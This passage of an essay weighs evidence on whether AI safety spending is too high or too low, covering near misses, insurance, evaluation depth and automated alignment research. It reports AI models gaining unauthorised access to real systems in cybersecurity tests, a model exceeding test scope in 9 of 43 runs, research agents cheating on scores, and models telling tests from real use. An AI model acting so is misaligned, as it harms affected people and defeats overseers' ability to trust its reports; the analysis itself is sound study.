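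Whether spending on nuclear safety was excessive also depends on what replaced nuclear power. Edson Severnini (2017) studied two large nuclear plants in the Tennessee Valley that closed in the 1980s, after regulators became stricter following the Three Mile Island accident. Coal plants replaced most of the lost electricity. Air pollution rose near the coal plants, and babies' birth weights appear to have fallen in the worst-affected places.

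Japan shut its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and electricity prices rose. Matthew Neidell and colleagues (2021) found that people used less heating as a result, and estimated that more people died from the cold than from the accident.

Both studies examine working plants that closed, so it is easy to observe what replaced them. When a plant was never built, researchers have to guess whether coal, gas or lower electricity use took its place. If it was coal, a rule that made nuclear plants safer but kept some from being built could still have increased the total number of deaths.

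### Which AI harms can economists count?

The most convincing of these studies had repeated events, a comparison group and a harm that researchers could count. Kessler and McClellan, for example, could compare deaths among thousands of similar patients under different laws. The evidence was much weaker where the harm was rare. To judge whether the 1962 law had made drugs safer, Peltzman had to guess how often another disaster like thalidomide would occur.

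Catastrophic AI risk has none of these advantages. Suppose a safeguard halves the risk of catastrophe from 1 percent a decade to 0.5 percent. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe rises only from 99 to 99.5 percent, so a decade without one would provide almost no evidence about whether the safeguard worked. If a catastrophe would affect every country, there is also no comparison group, and after an extinction nobody would be left to collect data on deaths.

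Many everyday AI harms, like heart attacks and car crashes, happen often enough to count. Chatbots give wrong medical advice, coding assistants introduce security flaws, and filters refuse harmless questions. Insurers can compare the accidents of self-driving cars with those of human drivers. Companies also change their models and filters frequently, which creates comparison groups. Cyberattacks are common too, but they are harder to measure because victims often hide them and attackers adapt to new defences.

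For the most dangerous uses of AI, the drawbacks of safety measures are much easier to count than the benefits. A company can count the biologists its filter turned away, but not the pandemics it prevented. The FDA had the opposite problem, because it could see the victims of bad drugs but not the patients who died waiting for good ones. Anyone who counted only the visible harms would tend to conclude that drug regulators were not cautious enough and AI companies were too cautious, whether or not either was true.

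## What evidence would show too much or too little AI safety?

The fact that AI has not yet caused a catastrophe is very weak evidence that companies already spend enough on safety. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 99.0 percent if the yearly risk is 0.1 percent, and 90.4 percent if it is 1 percent. Ten such years therefore favour the lower risk by only about 1.09 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two risks equally likely would end up 52 percent confident in the lower one, and would need about 254 years without a catastrophe to reach odds of 10 to 1.

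Even a record that long could not show whether safety spending had helped. Suppose one economist believes safety work cut the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, while another believes the risk was always 0.1 percent and the work achieved nothing. Both expect the same history, so that history cannot settle whether to keep paying for the work.

Real disagreements are wider than this. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and experts. The concerned group put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. If the risk is spread evenly over the years, a decade without a catastrophe is about 1.03 times as likely under the sceptics' estimate as under the concerned group's. The participants therefore looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose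 answers would change their beliefs the most.

The same approach works for safety spending. An observation is useful only if it would turn out differently with too much spending than with too little.

| Observation | If spending is too high | If spending is too low | Route to excess it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company adds money or computing power to safety research | Risk barely falls | The harm prevented exceeds the cost | Duplicated research |
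| Safety teams list the flaws they know about | Only minor or very expensive ones remain | Serious flaws with affordable fixes remain | Spending to look trustworthy |
| Evaluators double their effort | They find nothing new | They find more serious flaws | Duplicated evaluation |
| Companies count near misses | Few occur, and several safeguards would have stopped each one | Many occur, and luck stops some of them | Safeguards that encourage more risk |
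| An insurer prices a safeguard | The discount is smaller than the cost | The discount is larger than the cost | Fear of lawsuits, costly rules |
| A company relaxes a safeguard | Harm hardly rises | Harm rises by more than users gain | Overcautious refusals, delay |

### Does another dollar remove risk?

The most direct evidence would be the amount of risk that an extra dollar of safety spending removes. Jones had to assume this figure, and Gan writes that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes. But researchers can measure progress on flaws for which tests already exist.

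In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to make small models less prone to ten such flaws, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). Five agents worked on each flaw for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour and see its scores on several benchmarks. The evaluation disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

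The best methods closed part of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, from 26 percent for sycophancy to 96 percent for exploiting loopholes in a task. They also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the study paid 28 experienced researchers $150 an hour to propose methods. The five agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea, at a total cost of about $130, not counting the chips that trained the models. One researcher's eight hours cost $1,200. But the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers could not revise their ideas. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that an earlier experiment on a different measurable problem cost $22 an hour including training, or about $18,000 for 800 hours.

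When research becomes more productive, the optimal amount to spend on it can fall. In the worked example from the start, where the expected loss is $100 billion and the optimum is $23 billion, making each dollar ten times as productive lowers the optimum to $4.6 billion and the remaining loss from $10 billion to $1 billion. A society that kept spending $23 billion on flaws like these would then be overinvesting. But if research initially achieves almost nothing, higher productivity raises the optimum by making spending worthwhile.

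These results concern benchmark scores, which are not the same as risk. If the ten flaws accounted for 5 percent of catastrophic risk, closing half of the gap on each might reduce total catastrophic risk by 2.5 percent, but nobody knows the true share. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. The agents also have no score to improve when a flaw is too new or rare to have a benchmark. The web version has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*.

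Claude Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 training examples to close 65 percent of the safety gap in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, while the released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 percent. The similar scores do not show that most of the full training was unnecessary, because Sonnet 5 was optimising the same audit that produced the scores, and the audit covers only ten flaws.

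Automated research can also look more productive than it is. Monitors caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that in three cases at the research group Arcadia Impact, people who read the agents' long logs often formed wrong impressions. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that such research could convince people that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if no agent deliberately sabotages the work. Spending on this kind of research could reduce safety.

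The agents scored about as well when they chose their own direction as when they started from a researcher's idea, so they needed little help choosing what to try. But benchmarks could score every attempt, and Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to check. There, someone has to judge which proposals are promising without a score.

Funding the wrong projects makes research spending less productive. Suppose a funder must choose between two proposals, one that would remove ten units of risk and one that would remove two. Choosing at random removes 6 units on average. Picking the better proposal 60 percent of the time removes 6.8, and picking it 80 percent of the time removes 8.4. Always picking it removes 10, two-thirds more than choosing at random for the same money. Where experts disagree about which projects are good, a low return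 on past spending may therefore mean that money went to the wrong projects, which cutting the budget would not fix.

### Known flaws that nobody has fixed

A company that spends too much on safety should have few serious flaws left that it could fix cheaply. But Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. That is some evidence of too little safety work, though researchers in most fields could say the same. Whether more spending is justified depends on how much harm the next project would prevent, and the number of unpursued ideas doesn't measure that.

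Incidents give firmer evidence. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during three cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two flaws in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both flaws in documents published with earlier models.

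Those two flaws may have remained because Anthropic spent too little on them, or because nobody yet knows how to remove them. In the second case, extra money might achieve little for years. The security failure is clearer evidence of underinvestment. An outside partner had misconfigured the tests, so models that were supposed to be offline were connected to the open internet. Checking the connection costs very little compared with alignment research and would have prevented real intrusions.

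Companies could make this evidence more useful by publishing how long each serious flaw has been open, what a fix would cost and why they have not fixed it. A flaw that is too expensive to fix has very different implications for the budget than one that nobody knows how to fix.

### What happens when evaluators look harder?

Anthropic's search for more incidents is a rare example of a large increase in effort. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did, and found the three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts, containing a fourth incident, that Anthropic came across while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in the first search, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked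 suspicious. The larger search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The first search was therefore too small, but repeating the last one would probably be a waste. That conclusion holds only for incidents this method can find. The search began by looking for signs of internet access, so it could have missed other kinds of harm. An AI reviewer may also overlook the same things as the models it reviews.

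Evaluators could estimate how many flaws they have missed using a method biologists use to estimate fish populations. Suppose two teams independently find 40 and 30 flaws, and 20 of these are the same. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60, and the teams have found 50 between them, so about ten remain. If 29 were the same, the estimate would be about 41, the same as the number found, and a third team would have little left to find. When the teams share blind spots, their lists overlap more and the estimate is too low.

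A search that finds no problem is reassuring only if it would probably have found one that existed. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerously misaligned. After a clean result from a test that catches 95 percent of such models, the chance falls to 0.6 percent. If the test catches only 30 percent of them, it falls to 7.2 percent. *Calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97 percent pass rate doesn't reveal the smallest misalignment a test could detect. Bengio and colleagues report that models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it disagreed with Anthropic mainly about this problem.

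METR returned to the problem in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report.

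If the risk is low mainly because models have weak capabilities, the low risk is not evidence that safety research has been productive. It isn't evidence of waste either, because research done now may protect against later models that could cause a catastrophe. Models may not stay this limited for long. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

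The tests are also becoming less informative. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that models now score close to the maximum on Anthropic's best tests of research tasks, so the tests can't measure further gains. More disclosure would help only partly. METR found that much of the evidence it had to leave out of its November assessment had several plausible interpretations.

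Companies could measure how sensitive their evaluations are by training flaws into some models and counting how many the evaluators find. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already cites the company's experience with adversarially designed training as part of its case that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. If evaluators who doubled their effort found many more of the planted flaws, the extra effort would probably be worthwhile on real models too.

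### Near misses

Near misses are much more common than catastrophes, so they provide evidence faster. Suppose a company would average ten serious near misses a year if its safety work were poor and two if it were good. Eight in one year would favour poor safety by about 131 to 1, compared with 1.09 to 1 from a quiet decade.

In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. The main protection left was therefore the model's own alignment, which failed in those nine runs.

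That rate doesn't apply to released products, which have more safeguards. But it shows that alignment alone was not enough, so removing the other safeguards as redundant would be a mistake. The institute has since stopped allowing internet access by default in its cyber tests, which is probably one of the cheapest ways to prevent a repeat.

Counts of near misses can rise because safety gets worse or because people look harder. For example, Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January, but the company found it in August. A fair comparison would keep the search method fixed and divide the number of near misses by the amount of use. Regulators should avoid punishing companies merely for reporting near misses, since companies could then improve their figures most easily by no longer looking for them.

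### Can insurance premiums reveal the right level?

An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to estimate how likely they are. Suppose it offers a developer $3 million a year off its premium for adopting a safeguard that costs $1 million. The safeguard probably prevents more harm than it costs, so a developer without it is spending too little. A discount of $200,000 would suggest that the safeguard is excessive, provided the policy covers all the harm.

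Insurance policies cover far less than the full harm from a catastrophe. Suppose a developer has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and its policy pays at most $1 billion. A safeguard that halves the chance prevents $50 million of expected harm a year but saves the insurer only $500,000. If the safeguard costs $5 million a year, a premium discount based on the insurer's savings would make it look excessive, even though it prevents ten times its cost in expected harm.

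In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) notes that insurers also sometimes underprice risks to win customers, and that insured companies have less reason to be careful. Trout proposes requiring a few major AI developers to insure the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, ideally through a mutual insurer, which its customers own. An insurer that covers only one developer would not meet the requirement.

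Such an insurer would have a strong reason to study catastrophic risk, but because there have been no AI catastrophes, its premiums would rest on much the same judgments that experts already disagree about. For now, premiums are likely to be better evidence about everyday accidents than about catastrophes, because insurers can compare prices with claims. Trout also works for a company that insures AI, although the company did not fund the article.

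### Changing a safeguard and watching

Relaxing a safeguard is the closest thing to an experiment, and one such change happened by accident. The blog commentary reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous requests. The gap led Anthropic to raise its past rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

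If misuse did not rise during those months, that would be weak evidence that the classifier was unnecessary, because people who wanted dangerous help did not know about the gap, and an announced change could have attracted them. Nobody noticed the gap for eleven months, which suggests that Anthropic was spending too little on checking whether its safeguards worked.

A planned trial would be more informative. A company could randomly assign accounts to a strict or a lenient filter, then compare the two groups on harm and on useful work lost. The trial would need about 430 dangerous requests in each group to distinguish a filter that stops 95 percent of them from one that stops 90 percent. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous, that means about 43 million requests per group. A company with a popular chatbot could collect that many, but experts would still have to identify the dangerous requests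 that each filter missed.

Nobody should run that trial on requests that could lead to a pandemic. A company can instead test its filters on dangerous requests written by experts, as the biology benchmarks do, and keep the model's answers from reaching anyone. It would then learn how many of those requests each filter catches, but not how many people would send such requests or what harm would follow.

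### Deciding before the evidence arrives

Companies and governments have to set safety budgets before most of this evidence exists. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" because acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting can leave society exposed.

One way to decide whether a safety programme is worth funding is to compare the costs of the two possible errors. Suppose a programme costs $10 billion and prevents $50 billion of harm if a suspected danger is real, but prevents no harm if it isn't. Running the programme wastes $10 billion if the danger isn't real, and not running it forgoes a net benefit of $40 billion if the danger is real. The programme is worthwhile if the danger has more than a 20 percent chance of being real.

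That threshold changes if one of the errors is reversible. If the government could cancel an unnecessary programme after spending only $2 billion, the programme would be worth starting at any probability above about 5 percent. If the danger would instead become clear early, so that starting late would lose only $5 billion, starting at once would be worthwhile only above 67 percent. Research grants run out and companies can loosen filters, but a licensing system may stay in place after it is no longer needed. Too little safety can also be hard to reverse, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

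A test is valuable only if its result could change the decision. The table gives the most society should pay for a test of whether the danger is real, assuming the test is quick and never gives a false alarm.

| Chance that the danger is real | Value of a perfect test ($ billion) | Value of a test that catches half of real dangers ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 1 |
| 20% | 8 | 4 |
| 30% | 7 | 1 |
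| 40% | 6 | 0 |

The perfect test is worth most when the danger has a 20 percent chance of being real, because the decision is closest there. At 40 percent, the weaker test is worthless, because the danger would have a 25 percent chance of being real even after a clean result, and the government would run the programme anyway. METR's doubts about whether Anthropic's tests would detect a higher risk therefore matter for spending as well as for safety. In this example, running more of the same tests could add no value, even if making them more sensitive could be worth billions.

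The form of a rule also determines which error it risks. Gan compares limits on hazard with rules that fix how labs use their computing power, such as an AI Futures Project example that reserves at least 25 percent for safety research and 70 percent for customers. A limit on hazard keeps the danger down but lets the delay grow if research turns out to be unproductive, while fixed shares make the delay predictable but let the danger vary. Enforcing a hazard limit also requires measuring the hazard, which evaluators can't yet do reliably. Measuring how a lab uses its chips is easier, so fixed shares may be more practical for now, even though 25 percent could turn out to be far too much or too little.

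Any rule should have a review date and conditions for changing it. A regulator might relax a testing requirement if evaluators find at least 90 percent of planted flaws and two audits in a row find nothing serious, and tighten it if near misses exceed a stated number. Writing the conditions down first makes it harder for either side to reinterpret the results later. Companies can still change their own thresholds. Anthropic, for example, reports updating two of its thresholds since its previous risk report. New evidence may justify such changes, but they are more credible when an outsider has to approve them.

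The rule needs a default in case nobody acts by the review date. Letting it expire makes sense if the harm it prevents is reversible, but if the harm is permanent, the rule should stay in force until someone makes the case for ending it.

### Do extreme stakes justify any expense?

At $10 million a life, the lives of 8.2 billion people are worth $82,000 trillion. A $1 billion safety project would therefore pay for itself if it lowered the probability of extinction by 1 in 82 million. If AI could kill everyone, it might seem from this calculation that no amount of safety spending could be excessive.

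This is a good reason to accept a lot of spending that later proves unnecessary. But higher stakes make each reduction in risk more valuable without increasing the amount of risk that the next dollar removes. In the worked example, raising the expected loss a thousandfold, from $100 billion to $100 trillion, raises optimal spending from $23 billion to $92 billion. Every tenfold increase in the stakes adds $23 billion, because each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before.

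How much the optimum rises depends on how quickly returns diminish. If spending x billion dollars instead divided the loss by 1 + x, the same increase in the stakes would raise the optimum from $9 billion to about $315 billion. That is a much larger increase, but spending beyond the new optimum would still be excessive.

The alternatives to AI safety spending can also have extreme stakes. A dollar spent on AI safety could have gone towards preventing an engineered pandemic, and if both AI and a pandemic could end humanity, the dollar should go wherever it reduces risk more. We can't count the full value of human survival as the benefit of a delay that does nothing to make AI safer. And if a safety project gives a lab enough false confidence to deploy a dangerous model, the high stakes are a reason to stop the project.

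Nobody can measure a change in extinction risk as small as 1 in 82 million, or even tell whether the risk rose or fell. A funder of such a project therefore has to rely on an argument about how the work would reduce the risk. Multiplying by $82,000 trillion doesn't make up for the lack of a convincing argument.
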